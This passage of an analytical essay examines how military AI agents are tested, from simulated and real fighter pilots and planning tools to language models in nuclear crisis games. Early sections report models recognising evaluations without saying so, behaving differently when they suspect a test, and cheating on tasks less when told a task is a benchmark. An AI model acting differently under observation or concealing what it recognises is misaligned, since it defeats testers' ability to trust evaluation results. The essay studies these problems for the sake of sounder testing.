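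Testers can use the current model if the campaign happens after its training ends. They have to establish when training ended, which is often uncertain, and block the agent's access to the web. They must also wait for a reliable record. The U.S. Air Force's survey of the 1991 Gulf War appeared two years after the fighting, and a model tested after a similar delay might already be out of use. Recent conflicts are also few, and testers may see only one side's reports. Until a reliable record exists, matched pairs with one altered fact are probably the best check on a model that armed forces intend to field.

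### Recognising the test

An agent that has never read about a war may still detect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

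A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting differently. If it doesn't mention a test, that is also weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

Testers see how an agent behaves when it suspects a test, but commanders need to know how it will behave when it thinks the war is real. Recognition distorts the results only if the agent behaves differently in the two cases, but the error is then systematic, and even 100,000 repetitions would not reduce it. An agent might hold back in a game because it expects the examiners to reward restraint, or escalate because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

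The evidence on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they tested did worse in safety evaluations than in similar real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Describing what the evaluation was meant to measure changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions.

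In a quick and tentative experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) added one line describing a task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53. Testers therefore cannot assume that a finding about one version holds for the next. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no indication of which way the behaviour changed, or by how much.

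More realistic tests may be harder to recognise, but a replay of a 1991 campaign is difficult to disguise because any model that can estimate the current year can infer from the date that it is a replay. Inventing names and altering facts can make recognition easier, since a war that matches nothing in the model's training data may be easier to identify as an exercise.

Testers can at least measure the effect by repeating a decision point with different statements of what the test is for, such as caution in one version and speed in another, and seeing how much the agent's orders change. They should also check for the opposite mistake, where an agent treats a real attack warning as part of a game.

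## Simulated pilots in a large exercise and in real flight

Some agents have moved from controlled tests into conditions their developers could not fully script. In the 1990s, software pilots joined large military exercises alongside people in simulators, and since December 2022 AI agents have flown a real fighter jet. In both settings, developers learned things their earlier tests had not shown.

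### TacAir-Soar

The US military planned to have about 50,000 simulated aircraft, vehicles and other units in its 1997 Synthetic Theater of War exercise, but could afford only about 1,000 human participants, so software had to operate the rest. Existing programs could drive a tank from point to point in formation, but a human controller had to step in for anything complicated, and training a controller took about six months. Researchers at the University of Southern California and the University of Michigan developed TacAir-Soar to fly missions without a controller's help.

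Before a mission, each software pilot received a briefing that set its role (leader or wingman), formation and task. In flight, it received numbers and symbols in place of the radar display, radio, instruments and view from the cockpit. Hand-written rules compared this information with the pilot's current goals. A goal such as defending an airfield led to a narrower one, such as intercepting an approaching aircraft, and finally to a command such as turning to a heading or firing a missile. When the situation changed, other rules replaced the goals that no longer fitted. A display could show these goals beside the map, so a tester could see why an aircraft had turned away.

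The developers also limited the agent's information, as Branley had done for his tank platoon. Its data on other aircraft roughly matched what a real pilot could detect, and it could not make turns beyond a human pilot's tolerance for acceleration. But it did not have to read dials or spot distant aircraft by eye.

Navy personnel checked the agents mostly by watching them and fighting against them. In two early demonstrations, the agents flew against expert human pilots in simulators, with few aircraft and restrictions on the humans' manoeuvres. The audience was enthusiastic. An expert can spot a manoeuvre that no pilot would make, but enthusiasm is hard to compare between versions of a program, and the restrictions removed many of the surprises that a human opponent can cause.

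An exercise in November 1994 had fewer restrictions. It linked about 2,000 units, including real aircraft that broadcast their positions, from 19 sites in the United States and Europe. TacAir-Soar flew on all four days and shot down human pilots in simulators more than once. But missile batteries the developers had not known about shot down some of its aircraft, and the human pilots behaved in ways the developers had not expected.

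Jones and colleagues report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that TacAir-Soar flew every US fixed-wing aircraft in the 1997 exercise for 48 hours without a break. It could carry out most US military missions for such aircraft and accept new orders in flight. This is good evidence that the software was dependable and could handle a wide range of tasks. It is weaker evidence of good judgement, because the exercise mainly needed pilots lifelike enough for the other participants to treat them as people. An agent could meet that standard and still lose fights that a good human pilot would win.

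### Helicopters that could not work together

The developers then used similar software for attack helicopters, and coordination broke down conspicuously. Hill, Gratch and Rosenbloom describe the fixes in *Flexible Group Behavior*.

Helicopter missions need much more teamwork than fighter missions. In a typical attack, a company of five to eight Apaches waits at a holding area while its scouts check that the firing position is safe. The scouts then call the others forward, and the helicopters rise from behind a hill, fire and drop back. At first the developers wrote this coordination into the plan step by step. According to Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), that was adequate with two or three pilots and few enemy vehicles, but it led to various failures in demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. Such a script could fail if, for example, the enemy shot down the scouts, because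 nobody would call the company forward and it might wait until it ran out of fuel.

The first fix was a general model of teamwork called STEAM. It gave the pilots explicit team goals, so they could respond together when they lost a teammate or when a goal no longer seemed achievable.

A second problem then appeared in less scripted demonstrations, where orders went out of date. The pilots reacted to the present and had no explicit picture of later steps, so they could continue with a plan even after a report showed that the rest of it would no longer work. The developers added commander agents that recorded what each step required and what it would achieve. Moving to the firing position, for example, required fuel at the assembly area. If the fuel was missing, the commander could find the steps that depended on it and replan them. A commander that had chosen a fast column because the route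 seemed clear could also switch to a slower, safer formation if intelligence reported an enemy there.

Even these commanders considered only their own units. In one scenario, a company commander had information that a neighbouring company was flying towards an enemy unit it had not detected, but sent no warning. The program could not infer that another company's plan was in danger. Hill and colleagues therefore extended the planner to reason about other units' plans and goals.

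A test that scored each helicopter's flying separately could have missed all of these faults. The pilots could fly and shoot, and often failed because they were following their orders.

### Five wins in a simulator

TacAir-Soar's developers wrote its rules by hand, but later teams trained simulated pilots with reinforcement learning. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams' agents fought one another at close range in simulated F-16s. The winning agent, from Heron Systems, also beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0, as Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) describe in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*.

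Lockheed Martin's agent came second and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by the same score. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe its design in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. They trained one program to gain a good position behind the opponent, one to take aggressive shots and one to take cautious shots. A fourth program chose among them ten times a second, and the chosen one moved the aircraft's controls 50 times a second. The simulation rewarded only damage to the opponent, which an untrained agent almost never inflicts, so the developers also rewarded the positions that lead to it.

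In an earlier evaluation, this agent fought 100 bouts against each of three software opponents. It won 191 of the 300, lost 57 and drew the rest. Five bouts against a human are a much smaller sample, since an agent that won only 55 per cent of its bouts would still win five in a row about one time in 20. Two different agents did it, which makes luck an unlikely explanation, but both had the same artificial advantages:

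| Part of the fight | In the simulation | In real combat |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's position and movement | Exact, with no sensor noise | Estimates from sensors and eyesight, with gaps |
| Opponent's damage | An exact number | Whatever the pilot can see |
| Shooting | Damage whenever the opponent was in a narrow cone ahead | Limited ammunition aimed at a moving target |
| Flying too low | Loss of the bout at 1,000 feet | A possible crash |
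| Other aircraft | None | Possibly many, on both sides |
| Time limit | A draw after five minutes | None, apart from fuel |

The damage rule probably affected tactics too. With the opponent inside the cone and d as the distance in feet, between 500 and 3,000, the rule was:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

The rate is 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet, whether the shot comes from in front or from behind. Pope and colleagues report that their agent took aggressive head-on shots. Two real jets flying nose to nose have very little time to fire and may well collide, so some of these wins may have depended on the rule. For future work, the team proposed giving the agent imperfect information and narrowing the gap between simulation and real aircraft.

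### The X-62A

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it and it can imitate other aircraft. AI agents flew it 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Some agents practised dogfighting and others fought at longer range.

The agents flew a real aircraft and had to respect real airspace boundaries, but the opponents and weapons existed only in software. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme manager as finding no major issues and "some differences compared to simulation-based results", but gives no details. The programme had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved at least a year.

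The team could take this risk because a safety pilot could take control and the aircraft had its own system of safety trips. These safeguards let engineers swap one agent for another within minutes, or update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours.

In 2023 the agents flew against F-16s flown by humans. They began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. According to *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024), two pilots sat in the cockpit to monitor the agents and switch between them, but they never had to take over the flying.

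That is an average of nearly 5,000 changed lines per flight, so the 21 flights did not all test the same software. Even if they had, 21 flights without a takeover would be consistent with a takeover rate of up to about 13 per cent per flight. Kohler also gives no score for the fights. The flights are therefore good evidence that learned agents can manoeuvre close to another jet under supervision, but they show almost nothing about whether the agents fight better than people.

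Engineers have published more detail about a safety system called Guardrails, which flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights with 14 test points, in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The system keeps a backup manoeuvre ready, a level 180-degree turn. It continually predicts how close the aircraft would come to any limit if it began that turn now, and mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

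command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from its limits and rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup turn is still safe. If λ is 0.25, the pilot asks for 4 g (four times normal gravity) and the backup turn needs 2 g, the aircraft receives a command for 3.5 g. In one test, the system had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and it did so while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor.

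The g-limit test showed a small mismatch between theory and flight. The system kept its commands between 0.2 and 4 g. In the equations, the aircraft's response lags behind the command but never goes past it, so the limits should have held exactly. In flight, the measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the delay between the command and the aircraft's response. But the lag in their equations could not cause an overshoot, so the real jet must have responded in some way that the equations left out. The error was harmless, and an engineer could allow for it by setting a slightly lower limit. Because a human was flying, the results don't measure an AI agent's skill, although the same system could supervise one.

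### Real sensors in 2026

According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors and had not faced contested environments, uncooperative opponents or missions beyond air-to-air combat. Two newer programmes were meant to go further. AIR would research fights between several agents with incomplete information, and VENOM would use F-16s in their operational configuration.

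Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* reports that missile-evasion manoeuvres flown by an agent on the X-62A were announced in February 2026. That April, the Test Pilot School connected an agent to a live infrared sensor on the aircraft. Earlier agents had received simulated data about their targets, but this one had to use the sensor's data to fly towards a real aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights.

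That is an advance on AlphaDogfight, where the agents had perfect information. However, Lockheed Martin makes both the agent and the sensor pod, and its release does not state whether the T-38 tried to escape or how many intercepts the agent attempted, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

According to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the school ran parallel tests in which it flew another developer's agent and tried stronger safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. The next upgrade will add a radar. An agent with two sensors will also have to resolve conflicts between their readings.

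### Planning a mission instead of flying it

The intercept agent started after people had chosen its target. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020), a preliminary study, Zhang and colleagues at the RAND Corporation looked at an earlier stage, AI-assisted mission planning. According to a summary by Pope and colleagues, Zhang's team tried several reinforcement-learning methods on air missions in AFSIM, an Air Force combat simulation, and found that agents could learn to cooperate.

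Suppose such agents learn to send a jamming aircraft ahead of a bomber. Engineers can measure on a test range how much the jammer weakens a radar, but not whether an enemy crew would switch the radar off, move its launchers or hold fire until the bomber came closer. Somebody has to program the crew's response, as with the simulated Iraqis in a replay of 1991, and the agents may learn a plan that works only against that program.

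Goecks and colleagues met a similar difficulty with ground forces. They trained an "artificial commander" in an adapted version of the computer game *StarCraft II* and in a military simulation, and it significantly outperformed both human players and a program that followed military doctrine. But they also cite Walsh and colleagues, who compared ten games with ten real command tasks and found that the games were very different from the tasks, mostly because games have fixed, well-defined rules that AI agents regularly exploit. The score alone cannot show whether an artificial commander won by exploiting such a rule or by planning well.

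### Why flight control is easier to check

Basic aircraft control transferred best from simulation to real flight. Agents trained in simulation could fly a real F-16 within its limits and close to another jet, though engineers kept revising the software. Sensing needed new work because in simulation the agents had received their opponent's position as exact numbers. The X-62A flights did not test the skills that the helicopter developers had to add, such as replanning and noticing that another unit is in danger. Those skills improved in simulation, but the X-62A results give no reason to assume that they would transfer as well as flying did.

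Flight control is easier to check because the laws of motion give definite predictions. For a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, with g as the acceleration due to gravity, they are:

load on the pilot = 1 / cos φ

radius of the turn = V² / (g tan φ)

At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the pilot should feel 2 g and the turn should have a radius of about 2.4 kilometres. Half a circle should take around 37 seconds. If the instruments show a radius of 2.6 kilometres in still air, the engineers know the size of the error and can correct the simulation and fly the turn again the same day. They can also repeat the turn at other speeds and heights to find where the simulation is reliable.

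The predictions in a campaign plan are rarely this easy to check. If an agent predicts that destroying a bridge will delay a division by two days, the division may arrive late because it ran short of fuel, or on time because its engineers had hidden a second bridge. Past battles can provide some checks, as with the simulations of 73 Easting, but each happened only once. Nobody can repeat the week with the bridge intact, and an enemy that has lost one bridge may plan differently the next time.

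## Officers grading plans made by machines

Nobody can rerun a campaign to check a plan, so testers often ask experienced officers whether the plan looks sound, as armies already do. In the most careful version, called a blinded expert rating, the judges do not know whether a person or a program made the plan. A study of an Army planning tool called CADET used this method. The US Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025 produced more dramatic numbers, but the Air Force has published much less about how it got them.

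### Nine judges and twenty packages

A US Army commander begins with a sketch of the operation and a short statement saying, for example, which task force will attack along which route. A staff of three or four people then typically spends two to eight hours working out the details and recording them in a synchronization matrix, a large table with time periods across the top and functions such as manoeuvre, intelligence and supply down the side. CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, does this step in about 20 seconds on a laptop. It uses rules to break each task into smaller ones and assign units, routes and times to them, and produces a plan of up to 500 actions.

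*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how CADET's developers compared its plans with human ones. They took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises, along with the matrices that human staffs had drawn by hand, and ran CADET on the same sketch of each attack. A retired Army officer then changed or deleted no more than 2 to 3 per cent of CADET's entries, so the judges saw machine plans that a person had already checked.

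The developers prepared each plan in two styles. They tidied the spelling and abbreviations in one copy of each human plan to make it look like computer output, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistencies to one copy of each CADET plan. This gave 20 packages, five of each kind. The nine judges were Army and Marine officers, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels. Each received four packages at random, never two from the same attack. They gave one mark out of ten for correctness and feasibility, another for completeness, and a third grade comparing the plan with typical Army work. A mark of 5 stood for typical quality.

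| Plan made by | Human-looking copy | Machine-looking copy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 3.9 | about 5.0 | 4.4 |
| CADET and an editor | about 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Kott and colleagues give the exact figures, and the two approximate figures follow from them if each kind of package had about the same number of reviews. The marks varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2.0. Kott and colleagues found the 0.2 difference between human and CADET plans statistically insignificant and concluded that the tool saved time without reducing quality.

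The second half of that conclusion goes too far. Nine judges with four packages each make 36 reviews, or about 18 for each kind of planner. If the reviews were independent, the uncertainty in the difference would be roughly:

standard error = 2.0 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.67

A 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors either way, so CADET's plans could have been anywhere from a point and a half worse than the human ones to a point better. The developers would have needed about 63 reviews of each kind of plan to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of one point.

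The judges' marks differed more by appearance than by planner. Copies that looked machine-made averaged about 4.7 and those that looked human-made about 3.9, whoever had made the plan. With so few reviews, this could be chance, but the comments suggest that form did matter. Some judges strongly disliked CADET's long, detailed matrices and apparently assumed that staff officers had wasted time on them. The disguise had evidently fooled those judges, but they were marking down a level of detail that may have had little to do with whether the attack would succeed.

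The evidence on speed is much better. People who had attended similar exercises estimated that four or five officers would have needed three or four hours for each human plan, or about 16 person-hours. CADET ran for less than two minutes and the editor worked for about 20, a total of about 0.4 person-hours. Measured in person-hours, the tool was about 40 times faster, not counting the time to enter the sketch. Even if the estimate for the human staffs was twice the true figure, the saving would still be large.

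A second experiment, at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, put two teams of eight officers through a fuller planning cycle. One team worked by hand and the other used CADET with several other aids. The plans were similar in quality, and the aided team finished much faster. But with only one team using each method, a difference in skill between the teams could have made the tools look better or worse than they were.

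### Measuring agreement between judges

Officers in the first CADET study often disagreed about the same plan, so some of the spread in grades came from differences between officers rather than between plans. Each plan package received fewer than two reviews on average, too few to estimate how much of the spread this explains. Kott and colleagues report the spread but no measure of agreement between the officers.

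The simplest measure is the share of plans on which two judges reach the same verdict. This can mislead, because two judges who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the plans. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

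In an invented example, officers A and B each judge the same 100 plans:

| | B: viable | B: not viable |
|---|---|---|
| A: viable | 70 | 10 |
| A: not viable | 10 | 10 |

The two officers agree on 80 of the 100 plans, so p₀ is 0.80. Each approves 80 per cent, so by chance both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the plans and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, making pₑ 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Most of the officers' agreement would be expected by chance because both approve so many plans.

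Now suppose that the two officers judge 100 plans from a better tool, and each rejects three, with no plan rejected by both. They agree on 94 plans. Chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03², or about 0.942, so kappa is about −0.03. Reporting "97 per cent viable, with 94 per cent agreement between judges" would sound impressive, even though the officers did not agree on any bad plan. Testers should publish the full table of verdicts, since kappa becomes unstable when nearly every plan passes.

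Marks out of ten need a weighted version of kappa, which treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 9. Kappa, weighted or not, measures whether the judges agree, not whether they are right. Two officers from the same school could approve the same bad plans for the same reasons and get a kappa of 1.

### The DASH experiments

DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each two-week run in Las Vegas, teams from several companies and one team of military programmers built software for a single step in managing an air battle. The Air Force then compared the results with those of crews working without the software.

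| Run in 2025 | Task | Time | Output | Share viable | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | One seventh of the time with software | Three times as many valid answers with software | No figure given | Software about level with people |
| July | Match weapons to targets | About 8 seconds; crews 16 minutes | 10 plans; crews 3 | About 70% for one tool | Subtle, such as ignoring cloud |
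| September | Build full courses of action | Under 1 minute; crews about 19 | No count given | 97% for the best tool; crews 48% | No invented facts observed |

The April figures come from an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario unaided, then faced similar ones with the new software, so they had already had some practice when they received it. Practice alone is unlikely to have made them seven times faster, but the Air Force could have removed the doubt by letting half the crews start with the software.

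Some of the plans the machines produced in July would not have worked. The Department of War's official statement, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, put the software's accuracy on par with human performance and reported that two companies had each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked with the team in charge, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks.

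Claude and the official statement could both be right, since the crews may have made just as many mistakes. The speed claims are harder to reconcile. By Claude's figures, the software delivered its batch of plans 120 times faster than the crew, or 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, called it "sixteen-fold faster" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. These numbers probably measure different things, perhaps the software alone in one case and a crew using it in the other.

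In the September run, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of the crews' plans. The simulation could not fully represent the weather, so staff announced events such as airfield closures themselves. The run was therefore a limited test of whether the developers had fixed the kind of mistake that Claude described.

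Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. He had deliberately given the crews problems outside their training and an hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman who had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but the winning company had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the text into a form its software could use. None of the tools was ready for operations, and building courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

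The comparison also sets the best of several tools, at 97 per cent, against the crews in general, at 48 per cent. Suppose that seven tools were equally good, each producing viable plans 90 per cent of the time, and judges looked at 30 plans from each. Any one tool would have an 18 per cent chance of producing at least 29 viable plans (97 per cent), and the chance that at least one of the seven would do so is about 76 per cent. Picking the best tool could therefore turn 90 per cent into 97 by luck, but this could not explain a gap of 49 points. The Air Force could remove the effect by testing the winner again on new problems.

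More seriously, Henley does not identify the people who judged viability, or state whether they knew which plans came from software. A follow-up in May 2026, which combined tools for three steps, was plainly not blind. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes the operators as "expert evaluators" of the software, with its developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement is useful for improving a tool, but it is a poor way to grade one because the evaluators had helped to shape what they were judging. One captain said his team needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task without the tool, and could finish five or six with it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

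Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account of a further run in July 2026, gives no viability figures. In it, Ohlund looks ahead to ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Officers will probably disagree more often about which answers to such problems are viable, so a viability percentage would be even harder to interpret without a measure of how much they agreed.

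### A viable plan has not met an enemy

A judge who calls a plan viable usually means that the units can reach their places in time, the weapons suit the targets and the fuel will last. The plan may still fail if the enemy does something unexpected. CADET uses rules to predict some enemy reactions. When one brigade has to pass through another's lines, for example, one rule predicts that enemy artillery will fire on it, and another adds return fire. CADET looks no further ahead than this sequence of action, reaction and counteraction. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent enemy might avoid the predicted reaction, in which case a large part of the plan would be wrong.

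Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying too heavily on numbers in this kind of planning, and cites the American "body count" in Vietnam as a past failure. The share of viable plans could also mislead if developers aimed for it. A tool could raise its score by proposing only safe, conventional attacks, which an enemy would find easy to predict. Testers could check for this by having the same opposing officers try to defeat human and machine plans without knowing which was which. Human umpires, or the software umpires covered in the next section, would still have to rule on the results.

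### Whether checking can keep pace

Claude concluded from the July run that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to confirm that each plan was viable. This check limits the benefit of generating plans quickly. An officer who took two minutes over each of the ten machine plans would need 20 minutes, longer than the crew took to write its own three plans. Checking 6,000 solutions at 30 seconds each would take 50 hours. In the CADET study, the editor's review took about nine tenths of the total time, so even instant software would have saved less than two minutes.

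The DASH tools ranked their suggestions so that operators could keep their workload manageable by looking at only the first few. They would then miss a good plan ranked fortieth, so testers have to grade the ranking as well as the plans. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-management programmes, argued for narrow uses of AI because people can then still judge roughly what the answer should look like.

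People may also check less as they become used to a tool. CADET let its users expand a plan a few tasks at a time and correct it along the way. They typically did this only a few times, and once they trusted the software they let it produce the whole plan at once. If 30 plans in 100 have a serious fault and the checker catches 80 per cent of the faulty ones, six bad plans get through. If growing trust cuts the catch rate to 40 per cent, 18 do. (These rates are invented.)

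Testers can measure how often officers catch bad plans by planting faults in some of them. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), which compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public, used a similar design for a simpler task. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then decided again after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The advice was given with high or low confidence and was sometimes wrong. In a version for planners, testers would mix sound plans with ones containing a known error, such as using an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. They would vary whether the plans were labeled as the work of a human staff or a program, and count how many bad plans the officers approved under each label.

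### Commanders approve human plans the same way

Human plans are also untested against an enemy when a commander chooses one. In the process that Kott and colleagues describe, the staff war-games each option on paper, and the commander compares the results and picks one. An army that accepts human plans on this basis has no obvious reason to demand more of a machine plan that blinded judges rate just as highly. The comparison can be fair even if nobody knows how either plan would do in battle. CADET's plans scored below the mark for typical quality, but the human plans did too, so the low scores don't affect this argument.

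This is a good argument, but it assumes that officers are equally likely to notice the faults in both kinds of plan. They know from experience how tired staffs go wrong, such as by forgetting fuel or putting two units on the same road. A program may never make those mistakes but still choose the wrong sensor for the weather. Two sets of plans could then get the same marks even though one had more hidden faults. The people who have to carry out a plan may also understand it less well if a program wrote it. CADET's users had some difficulty following its matrices, although they normally used that format. Kott and colleagues suggest that such a matrix works well as shorthand for one's own thinking but less well for presenting someone else's.

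The argument applies better to CADET than to DASH, because both sets of CADET plans came from the same sketches and went to the same blinded judges. Ohlund could fairly answer that the stress in DASH was realistic, because crews in a war would also face unfamiliar problems with little time. But a headquarters whose information changes every hour could not count on a company to clean the data first. A fairer test would use new problems, give the crews the same cleaned data as the software, and hide the source of each plan from the judges. The crews might then do better than 48 per cent and the best tool worse than 97.

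## Language models as players and umpires in war-games

A plan that officers have judged viable must still work against an opponent who responds to it. Language models can now play that opponent or both sides, and can also act as umpire, ruling on what each move achieves. Most published games with model players are about crises between nuclear powers, so they test a national leader's judgement more than the planning of a campaign.

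### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army.

Each turn began with a reflection in which the model assessed the crisis, judged whether the opponent had kept its word so far, and rated its own skill at forecasting. It then predicted the opponent's next action with high, medium or low confidence. Finally, it publicly signalled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Each step's output went into the next, so the model stated its belief before it gave its order, as a replay of 1991 would also require.

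Both players acted at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the following turn. A signal could therefore only build or damage the sender's reputation for later turns, not warn the opponent of the current move.

The players chose from 30 actions described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number that the models did not see: 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for a threat of strategic attack and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which raised the action by one to three steps. Only the player whose action was raised knew that it was an accident.

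Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The table leaves out the games of self-play:

| Model | Open-ended games (won–lost) | Games with a deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, however badly it was losing. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once.

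### Passive until the deadline

GPT-5.2 played very differently depending on whether the game had a fixed end. In open-ended games it signalled restraint and then showed it, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. Its highest action per game had a median of 175, well below nuclear use. In games that ended on a fixed turn, the median was 900, and it used nuclear weapons or went further in every game.

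A tester would have found the model excessively cautious after running only the open-ended games, and reckless with nuclear weapons after running only the others. Either finding would have been accurate for the conditions tested, but would not have helped anyone predict the other.

Claude made this mistake on turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff. It was close to winning, and it saw GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic attack instead and won the game.

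GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games, all of them among the eight with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random, this would have happened only about 3 per cent of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the change. It is less certain that the deadlines caused it. Payne acknowledges that they were part of the scenarios, which also had different stakes, such as the survival of the regime or the fear of a first strike.

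Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, separated the two in a much simpler game. In each round, two agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. Every game could last up to ten rounds, but Chupilkin told the agents this in only some games. Conflict ended 65 per cent of the 80 games in which the agents did not know the length and all 80 in which they did.

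Knowing the end date can evidently make models more aggressive on its own, but it may have worked differently in Payne's games. Chupilkin's agents reasoned backwards from the last round. If the other side would attack then, it was better to attack one round earlier, and so on. They attacked after 1.7 peaceful rounds on average, long before the end, whereas GPT-5.2 made its most extreme moves at or near the deadline.

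Payne's scoring rule rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Escalation had a drawback, since fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a side that held back lost territory whenever its opponent escalated. Payne treats Claude's success as support for the strategist Herman Kahn's idea that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, but the scoring rule would tend to produce that result however the models reasoned.

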